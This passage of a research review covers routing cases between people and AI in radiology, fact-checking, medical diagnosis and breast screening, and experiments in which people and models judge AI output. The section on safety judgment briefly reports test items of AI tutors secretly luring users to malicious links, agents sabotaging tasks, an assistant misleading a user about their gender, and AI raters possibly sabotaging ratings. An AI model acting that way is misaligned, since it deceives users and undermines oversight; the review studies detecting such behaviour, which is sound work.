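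| Fee | One option for everything | One option for each finding | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.782 |
| 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| 0.05 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.742 |

The options in the middle column were picked using the test results, which gives that column an advantage. Even so, it suggests that at least half of the router's gain came from distinguishing the two findings, which a hospital could do with a one-line rule. At the highest of these fees, the simple rule did slightly better than the router. The test covered only 65 X-rays, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

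When radiologists' time was free, the best single option for every case was a radiologist with the AI's help. This fits poorly with the original study's conclusion that hospitals should rarely combine the two, but that conclusion was about designs that choose an option for each case, which are less crude than using one option for all of them.

### What this says about choosing among radiologists

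No system in these studies chose between individual radiologists. Gao and colleagues show in theory how to add individual experts to the router's options, but their test treats all 159 radiologists as one source. Sun and colleagues similarly merged several radiologists into a composite reader.

This is because there are few data on each radiologist. In the largest version of the experiment, each radiologist read 30 cases without the AI and assessed 15 findings on each, or 450 assessments in all. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a radiologist's measured accuracy is at least 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the average benefit of the AI. For a single finding, such as airspace opacity, each radiologist made only 30 assessments, and the standard error is about 5.5 points. A router could learn only about large differences in how well radiologists spot opacity from these data.

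The data do support some less ambitious decisions. For each type of finding, a hospital could decide whether to involve a radiologist at all. It could also decide which radiologists should see the AI's predictions based on their overall accuracy and confidence, which it can measure more precisely than their skill at each type of finding.

### How people change when a system hands them cases

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that people will work in the same way once a router starts sending them cases. Training the router on their old decisions relies on that assumption.

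Seeing an AI's advice can reduce the effort people put into a case. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%. Seeing the AI's probability also made them roughly a tenth less likely to look things up. This did little harm overall, but on statements that the AI rated as probably false, the accuracy of their own judgment fell by nearly three points. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, so the problem may be worse in other jobs. Handing the case over without advice avoids this problem, because the person has no AI answer to rely on.

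People's accuracy on a case also depends on what they know about it. Without the AI, the fact-checkers were right on 61% of the statements that it considered probably false. When they saw that such statements had a 24% chance of being true, they were right on 73%. A router trained only on unaided decisions would have badly underestimated their accuracy with this information.

Even without a prediction, people can learn something about a case from the fact that the system delegated it. About 65% of all the statements were true, but only 57% of those that the system delegated without advice were, and the researchers told participants this figure. A bank analyst who sees only flagged applications might work out without being told that fraud is more common among them than among customers in general, and may become stricter.

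Researchers have also tested whether people should know why they were given a case. According to Gao and colleagues, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that people could do better when they knew the AI had deferred a case but didn't see its prediction. Being told about the deferral may have prompted them to take more care without giving them an answer to copy. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI chose which cases to delegate to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The researchers attributed the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their ability to do the task.

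More confidence doesn't always help, since overconfidence was the fact-checkers' most damaging mistake. A system that chooses among several experts could tell each of them, "You are our best reader for this kind of scan." That might lead a radiologist to look more carefully, or to dismiss a warning from the AI or a colleague. A hospital could test this by sending some scans to the best-matched radiologist and others to whoever is free, and choosing at random whether to tell the radiologist why they received the scan.

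## Experiments in which people and models check AI output

AI developers rely on human judgments to train and test their systems. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give answers that people would rate highly. If the raters miss a mistake, training can reward it. As models produce longer and more complicated output, mistakes become harder for people to spot.

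Developers can use another AI as the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping people involved as well, because an AI rater may have weaknesses that people don't share, a very capable one might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and only people can settle what they want in completely new situations.

Rishub Jain co-wrote that study at Google DeepMind and led two later ones, from May and October 2026. The October study is from Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to work on combining human and AI judgment.

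### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain and colleagues asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web for evidence. It checked each sentence up to 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as its confidence. The human raters were 475 members of the public, who gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings. Trained fact-checkers supplied the right answers.

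The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 62%, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also did better than the AI only where the AI was unsure.

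Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. When they later collected new ratings and kept the cut-off, the combination reached 90.3%. That is reassuring, although they used the same sentences and AI answers.

They also tried nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The only one that clearly worked was showing the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

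In a larger round, a vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of this gain. By the final round, individual raters working without help were right 74.1% of the time, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%, so advice that helps beginners can make more practiced raters less accurate.

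### A wider range of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether this success would carry over to other kinds of question. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of 420 members of the public, and combined some of the human answers by majority vote.

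One source was dropped because it was too easy for the AI. Part of the remaining data was used to set up the routers, which were then tested on the other 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, the human vote on 49.9%, and the best router on 69.3%. The best router therefore got about four more questions right than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so better routing could have improved accuracy more than the routers did. The routers used stated confidence to decide whom to ask, which works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. A common measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. On the deception transcripts, every confidence measure that Xu and colleagues tried scored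 about 0.5.

Recalibration can't fix this problem. It can lower an overconfident 90% to a more realistic 60%, but right and wrong answers that had the same confidence before will still have the same confidence afterwards.

The content of the questions looked more promising. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to do something unsafe. People caught attempts to obtain a researcher's email address that GPT-5-mini missed, but overlooked suspicious links that it caught. In another set, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI detected payments of the wrong amount. Xu and colleagues suggested that a router could use such patterns, although some were based on only a few transcripts.

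They also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts on which the AI was unsure. In one transcript, the tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI split the question into ten about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception transcripts in the test, so a system that chooses the right person can still fail by asking them the wrong question.

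### Eight tests of safety judgment

Shi and colleagues focused on tasks that matter for AI safety. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 members of the public. The questions included whether a household robot should carry out a request, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The AIs were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

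Committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have reached 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been about 21.7% and the oracle would have reached 87.0%, so shared errors removed much of the possible gain.

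Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, so the opportunity would probably be smaller on easier tasks.

Part of the 12.7% is also likely to be luck. In one dataset, people and models had to guess which of two replies a user had preferred. On the test questions, committees were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, both close to chance. The oracle reached 70.4% on this dataset, while an oracle choosing between two independent coin tosses would be right 75% of the time. Nearly a fifth of the test questions that the committees got right and Sonnet got wrong came from this dataset, and a router may have had little chance of predicting them.

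### Routers that rarely beat the better source

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of calibrating it and a pairing of people with an AI. For each configuration, they picked whichever routing policy did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, the chosen policies scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

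The table shows the percentage of test questions that each source got right, and the results of one router that chose between Sonnet and the committee:

| Task | Test questions | Committee | Sonnet | Gemini | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| Requests to a household robot | 511 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| Preferred replies | 412 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
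| Deceptive messages | 371 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| Facts that need a web search | 240 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 89.2 | 86.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 106 | about 61 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| Bias and fairness | 58 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| All | 3,163 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 68.0 |

Across all the questions, this router beat Sonnet by about one point, out of a possible 12. A simpler rule that ignored confidence, sending every robot request to the committee and everything else to Sonnet, would have done as well, scoring 68.1%. That rule relies on hindsight, since the test results show which task to give to people, but it suggests that the confidence scores added little.

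One reason is that confidence was only a weak guide to who was right. On a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the three committee members scored 0.64.

The routers could also miss errors that a model made consistently. On unsafe robot requests, one router compared the consistency of Sonnet's answers over five attempts with the level of agreement among committee members, and it chose Sonnet when the two were equal. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 requests that the committee got right, so the router kept all 39 errors. Another router always chose Gemini and missed all 418 corrections that committees could have made.

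Even an accurate warning that the AI is unsure doesn't mean a person would do better. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, committees won 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet on cultural questions and lost 17, but on the reasoning puzzles they won 11 and lost 17.

Shi and colleagues also tested routing by content. They gave another model instructions based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found, and asked it to send each question to people or to an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, routing scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the deceptive messages, routing scored about five points higher than the AI, but sending all of them to people would have added another six or seven points.

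Some narrower patterns might be more useful. In the cultural questions, people and models marked each of several proposed answers as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, committees were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Sending only these questions to people would have produced 73 more right answers out of 1,227, a gain of about six percentage points. However, Shi and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the results. Nearly all of these questions also had exactly one true answer, and telling Sonnet this might have fixed many of the errors without asking anyone.

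On the simpler robot requests, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that committees accepted. But Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe requests that committees refused, while committees correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. The people on the committees seem to have been more cautious than Sonnet, but not necessarily better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Comparing them at the same refusal rate would help to separate caution from skill, as it would with strict and lenient bail judges.

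### Fewer corrections after advice

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of advice with other groups of raters. One group saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. Another group worked with Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Committee accuracy was 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's help, compared with 62.5% for people working alone.

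These differences are small, but committees corrected far fewer of the models' errors when they saw the suggestions. Committees working alone gave the right answer on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while those that saw its suggestions did so on only 20.6%. For Gemini, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Across the 3,957 questions, the number of Sonnet's errors that committees could correct fell from about 500 to about 280. Committees that saw suggestions did better on questions that the models got right, but a router could have used the model's answer on those.

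In one conversation, an assistant assumed a user was male and told them that people in their demographic group were less likely to have an eating disorder. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions said it was not deceptive, although one of the suggestions was the correct answer.

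The advice may not have caused the whole drop, because Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. The advising models also couldn't search the web, whereas the versions of Sonnet and Gemini in the main comparison could on two of the datasets. On the questions that needed a search, committees with Sonnet's suggestions were 26 points less accurate than those without, so poor advice probably contributed to the drop.

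Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues avoided this problem when they saw evidence without a verdict.

### A person or a second model

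An organisation that already has one AI could add a second AI instead of a person. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the test questions, an oracle would have reached 74.9% accuracy choosing between the two models and 79.1% choosing between Sonnet and the committee. Committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

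Other research finds that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The vote did worse partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave weaker models as much weight as the best one.

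Models can make these shared errors confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it consistently over repeated attempts. The sample is small, but the result is another reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that an answer is correct.

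A perfect router would therefore gain more from adding people than from adding a second model. With simple rules, people had no such advantage. Using Gemini for the robot requests and web searches, and Sonnet for everything else, would have scored 68.5% on the test questions, slightly more than the 68.1% from sending the robot requests to people. Both figures rely on hindsight. Still, a developer without a good router might gain as much from a second model, and would save three people's time on each question.

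The "person" in this comparison is a committee of three. On the cultural questions, individuals averaged 60.2% and committees 71.0%. Some of the human contribution therefore came from pooling opinions, and a single rater would add less.

### What a test with specialists would need

None of the three studies chose among people by skill. They used members of the public, and their main routers chose between an AI and a combined human answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that specialists could change the results, especially on questions that need expert knowledge. On the graduate-level science questions, the lay raters' vote was right 44.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68.2% of the time. Those figures give little evidence of what a working chemist would add.

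Shi and colleagues also collected too few answers per person to compare individuals precisely. On the cultural questions, 91 people working alone gave about 40 answers each, so the standard error of one person's accuracy is nearly eight percentage points. On the robot requests, 11 people gave about 175 answers each, so the standard error is about three points. That might be enough to identify someone who is much better overall, but not who is best at each kind of request.

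Suppose a developer wants to choose among a chemist, a doctor, a lawyer and a security engineer. All four should independently judge the same AI answers in all four fields before seeing any AI's verdict. As with the fraud analysts, detecting a difference between 70% and 90% accuracy takes about 60 answers in each field, so each specialist would have to judge 240. The developer would then need new answers to test the router.

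A fair test would compare the router with a rule that sends each answer to the specialist in its field, since this rule needs no training data. The other comparisons should be with the best specialist working alone and with a second AI. To measure the effect of advice, the developer could randomly choose which answers the specialists judge with an AI's help.

The right answers would have to come from a source other than the specialists being tested. An experimenter could insert known errors into sound answers, but someone who is good at finding planted errors may be worse at finding the ones that models make.

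## Medical readers: choosing one, pooling several, and AI in breast screening

A hospital that doesn't know which doctor is best for a case can ask several and combine their answers. This takes more staff time than sending the case to one person, but it doesn't require a record of who is good at what. Many breast screening programmes already work this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), and colleagues settle the doubtful cases. As these programmes add AI, they have to decide who sees the cases it flags.

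### Merging ranked diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested pooling on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case described a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, about 19 per case, and each answer was either one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

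Software first matched different names for the same illness, using a standard dictionary of medical terms. It then scored every diagnosis that anyone had suggested:

score = the sum, over every source that listed the diagnosis, of (the source's weight ÷ the diagnosis's rank on its list).

Suppose two doctors each have a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.5. One doctor puts pneumonia first, the other puts heart failure first, and the model puts asthma first, but all three put a blood clot in the lungs second. Pneumonia and heart failure score 1 each and asthma scores 1.5, while the clot scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75 and tops the pooled list. If the patient has a clot, a router could not have ranked it first, because all three lists it could choose from start with a wrong diagnosis.

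An earlier version of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), gives the rule for setting the weights. Every source starts with a weight of 1. Each time it gets a training case right, its weight rises by the share of the group that got the case wrong. In a group of five, a source gains 0.8 if it alone is right and nothing if all five are right. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

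Each model had its own weight, but all 3,669 doctors shared a single weight because they had answered only about 11 cases each on average, too few to weight them individually. The study therefore tests how many doctors to ask and whether to add a model, but not which doctors to ask.

### What pooling gained

A single doctor listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases on average. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, included it in its top five diagnoses in 65.0% of cases, all five models together in 71.8%, and groups of five doctors in 78%. Doctors and models combined did better than either alone.

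Even weaker sources helped, because they made different mistakes. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single doctor had listed it roughly a third of the time, and groups of five doctors 55% to 65% of the time. Models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong.

The thousands of possible diagnoses also help explain why pooling worked better here than in many yes-or-no tasks. On a yes-or-no question, three sources that are each right half the time gain nothing from a majority vote. But if there are many possible answers and the wrong ones never coincide, any answer that two sources share must be right. With a random pick when all three differ, the group is right 62.5% of the time. Real errors do sometimes coincide, so this is the most favourable case.

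Each additional doctor raised accuracy, but by less than the one before. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The pattern was the same in the five most common specialties, which included cardiology and neurology.

Doctors still in training did about as well as senior doctors, so Zöller and colleagues treated both as one group. Medical students were less accurate, but mixed groups of students and models could outperform individual doctors and even groups of doctors.

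Pooling was better at producing a shortlist than at naming a single diagnosis. The five models together put the right diagnosis first in 48.2% of cases, compared with 48.7% for Claude 3 Opus alone. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Adding doctors helped the best model least, so today's much stronger models would probably gain less from the same doctors.

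### Newer tests with scans

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues asked 11 radiologists to predict whether a brain tumour would light up after an injection of contrast dye, using only scans taken without the dye. Each radiologist read 100 cases with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving the AI the radiologist's prediction and confidence. The scores below average the accuracy on tumours that did and didn't light up:

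| Who makes the final prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI that receives the radiologist's prediction | 84.1% |

The radiologist and the AI together scored 74.3% when the radiologist made the final decision and 84.1% when the AI did. The AI's gain of 1.7 points could be random, but the 9.8-point difference between the two arrangements is too large to be chance. A hospital that wants both opinions may do better combining them with a formula than asking the radiologist to weigh the AI's.

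The formula can also depend on the doctor's seniority. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) describes a system for detecting when the structure connecting the two halves of an unborn baby's brain is missing. The AI's estimate counts for 70% of the final score when the doctor is junior and 50% when senior. With senior doctors, the system reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone. The test had 100 cases, so the difference is about one case.

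Measured accuracy would be a better basis for such weights than seniority, though seniority is convenient. In the brain tumour study, radiologists' years of experience didn't significantly predict their unaided accuracy, although 11 people are too few to rule out a connection.

### When to pool and when to choose

A majority vote of three independent readers, each right 80% of the time, is right 89.6% of the time. A specialist who is right on 92% of the same cases does better alone, with a third of the reading. Five such readers would reach 94.2% and beat the specialist, but with five times as much reading.

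A majority vote works without anyone knowing who the specialist is. Suppose one of three readers is right on 92% of one type of scan and the other two are right on 74%. A majority vote would be right on 90.2%. To match that, a router that sends each scan to one reader would have to pick the specialist about 90% of the time. Few organisations have the records to identify their specialists that reliably.

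A vote can also overrule the one person who knows the answer. If the specialist's two colleagues are each right on only 65% of the scans, the majority vote is right on 84%, compared with 92% for the specialist alone. Voting also helps less when readers make the same errors. If three 80% readers all give the same answer on half of the scans and make independent errors on the rest, their vote is right 84.8% of the time instead of 89.6%.

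Hospitals can also combine the two approaches by having two ordinary readers look at every scan and sending only their disagreements to the specialist. Two independent readers who are each right on 80% of scans will both be right on 64%, both be wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. If the specialist is right on 92% of the disputed scans, the team is right on 93.4% of all scans. This is better than having the specialist read every scan, and the specialist sees only about a third of them.

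Disputed scans are probably harder than average, so 92% may be optimistic. The arrangement still beats having the specialist read every scan if the specialist is right on more than 87.5% of the disputed ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on these scans adds about a third of a point to the team's accuracy, so the choice of tiebreaker can matter a lot.

An AI can take the place of one of the two first readers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. If all three are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, accuracy is again 89.6%, but each case takes an average of 1.32 human readings, compared with 2.32 for two people and a human tiebreaker.

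The researchers simulated this procedure with existing human and AI answers on six datasets, covering skin cancer, fake videos, forecasts of world events and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the AI alone was even more accurate on all six datasets, because people and the AI made too many of the same errors for the second person to close the gap in accuracy.

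Berger and colleagues averaged their results over every possible pair of people, so the second person was in effect a random colleague. Their results don't show whether a well-chosen tiebreaker could have beaten the AI.

### Deferral in medical imaging

Another way to save staff time is to let the AI decide the clearest cases alone. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) calls its version decision referral. The AI scores each mammogram for how suspicious it looks. The system classifies mammograms that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the cases in between.

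They tested the rule on past mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training data, including 2,793 with cancers found by screening. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers a reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

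The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but decision referral beat both the AI and the average radiologist because the AI was very accurate on the mammograms it was sure about. It correctly classified 63% of all mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident warnings.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed a related system, CoDoC. It uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which clinicians are more likely than the AI to be right, and sends new cases with those scores to clinicians. On past UK screening data, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with two readers and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

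Neither system chooses among clinicians. Leibig and colleagues averaged the decisions of each mammogram's two original readers, and CoDoC defers to a hospital's usual process as a whole.

### Double reading and arbitration

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. If either sees something suspicious, the case usually goes to a further discussion, called arbitration or a consensus conference, to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The main purpose of this step is to avoid unnecessary recalls without missing many cancers.

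Replacing one of the two readers with an AI would save only a small part of radiologists' time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading screening mammograms accounts for 9% of the work of radiologists at Norway's breast centres. Removing one reader would save half of that.

Extra recalls could easily cancel the time saved. The estimate allows one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman, so each extra recall takes as much time as 60 readings. Norway recalled 3.2% of the women it screened in 2024. Under the same assumptions, an increase to just under 5% would use up the entire saving.

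### Three large studies of AI in screening

Three recent studies compare screening with and without AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed routine screening in Germany (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had British readers arbitrate old cases (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

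In each pair of figures below, the first is without AI and the second with it:

| | Germany | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 461,818 | 45,602 | 105,915 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.7, 6.7 | 7.6, 7.8 | 5.0, 6.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 38.3, 37.4 | 42, 39 | 20, 22 (interim) |
| Change in reading workload | Not measured | About a third less | 44% less |

The programmes screen women at different ages and intervals, so the figures are comparable within each country but not between countries.

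#### Germany: an alert for the reader

In the German study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose for each mammogram whether to use software with AI support. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and a case counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the software.

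AI support was associated with one more detected cancer per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients may be smaller than the increase in detection.

The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups weren't alike. The table therefore gives rates that Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each mammogram and how suspicious the AI rated it. The adjustment matters most for recalls. Before it, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.4 in the other group. A check for remaining bias in the cancer detection result found almost none, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

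Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. The researchers couldn't time radiologists who worked without the software, so the study doesn't show how much time the AI saved. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, which were 57% of the total, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

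#### UK: an AI as the second reader

Warren and colleagues used mammograms from two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with a Google AI system's. They then asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases from the arrangements with and without the AI.

Sensitivity was 49.2% when AI replaced the second reader, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. These figures look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody could have seen at the time. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. The study allowed a loss of up to five percentage points on either measure, so the AI met its standard for replacing the second reader.

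The AI halved the number of initial readings but created more disagreements. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall, arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125.

Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and report time savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres. These are percentages of the time spent on initial readings alone. As a share of all reading time, including arbitration, the savings are 33% and 34%. They would be slightly smaller in practice, because the AI couldn't process 8.7% of the women's mammograms, which two people would still have to read.

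#### Sweden: one reader or two

In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group, with 44% less reading. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, only about one in eight of the group's mammograms had two readers. The recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

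The final results cover *interval cancers*, which women discover between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI support wasn't substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may still help, and the expert panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

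MASAI's rule is a form of selective pooling, since only the mammograms most likely to show cancer get a second opinion. It depends on the AI's score identifying those mammograms well enough. In a Norwegian dataset, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 12.9%. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening.

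### Who receives the cases the AI passes on

In Germany, an alert goes to the radiologist who has just cleared the mammogram. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other reader might have caught some of these anyway. Eisemann and colleagues didn't test whether a different radiologist would have responded better to the alerts than the one who had cleared the mammogram.

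Suspicious German cases then go to a consensus conference, which includes both original readers and at least one head radiologist. The study didn't compare conferences with different members. The Swedish trial's rule sets how many radiologists read each mammogram but doesn't choose which ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which mammograms with high AI scores went straight to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

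The UK study shows how much can depend on the people who make the final decision. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds and 34% of those found at the next round, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. But the arbitrating pairs rejected most of the flags from the first reader and the AI, so only 9% and 8% of the cancers remained flagged, compared with 6% of each group for two human readers.

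Pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. For 84 of them, experts had marked where the cancer was. The AI marked the right place in 44 of these cases, though in 20 of the 44 it also marked other areas. In 36 cases it marked only the wrong place. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI found only one of them. If the pairs had accepted the 44 correctly placed warnings, sensitivity would have been about six percentage points higher.

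A better pair would have to recognise more of the AI's true warnings without accepting many more false ones. Accepting warnings more readily would not be a good way to do this, because the pairs correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 warnings about women without cancer.

The pairs in the study depended mainly on who was working at the same time, as in ordinary practice. The readers had 3 to 36 years of experience. Warren and colleagues recorded which pair arbitrated each case and allowed for this in their statistics, but they didn't report whether some pairs were better at recognising the AI's true warnings.

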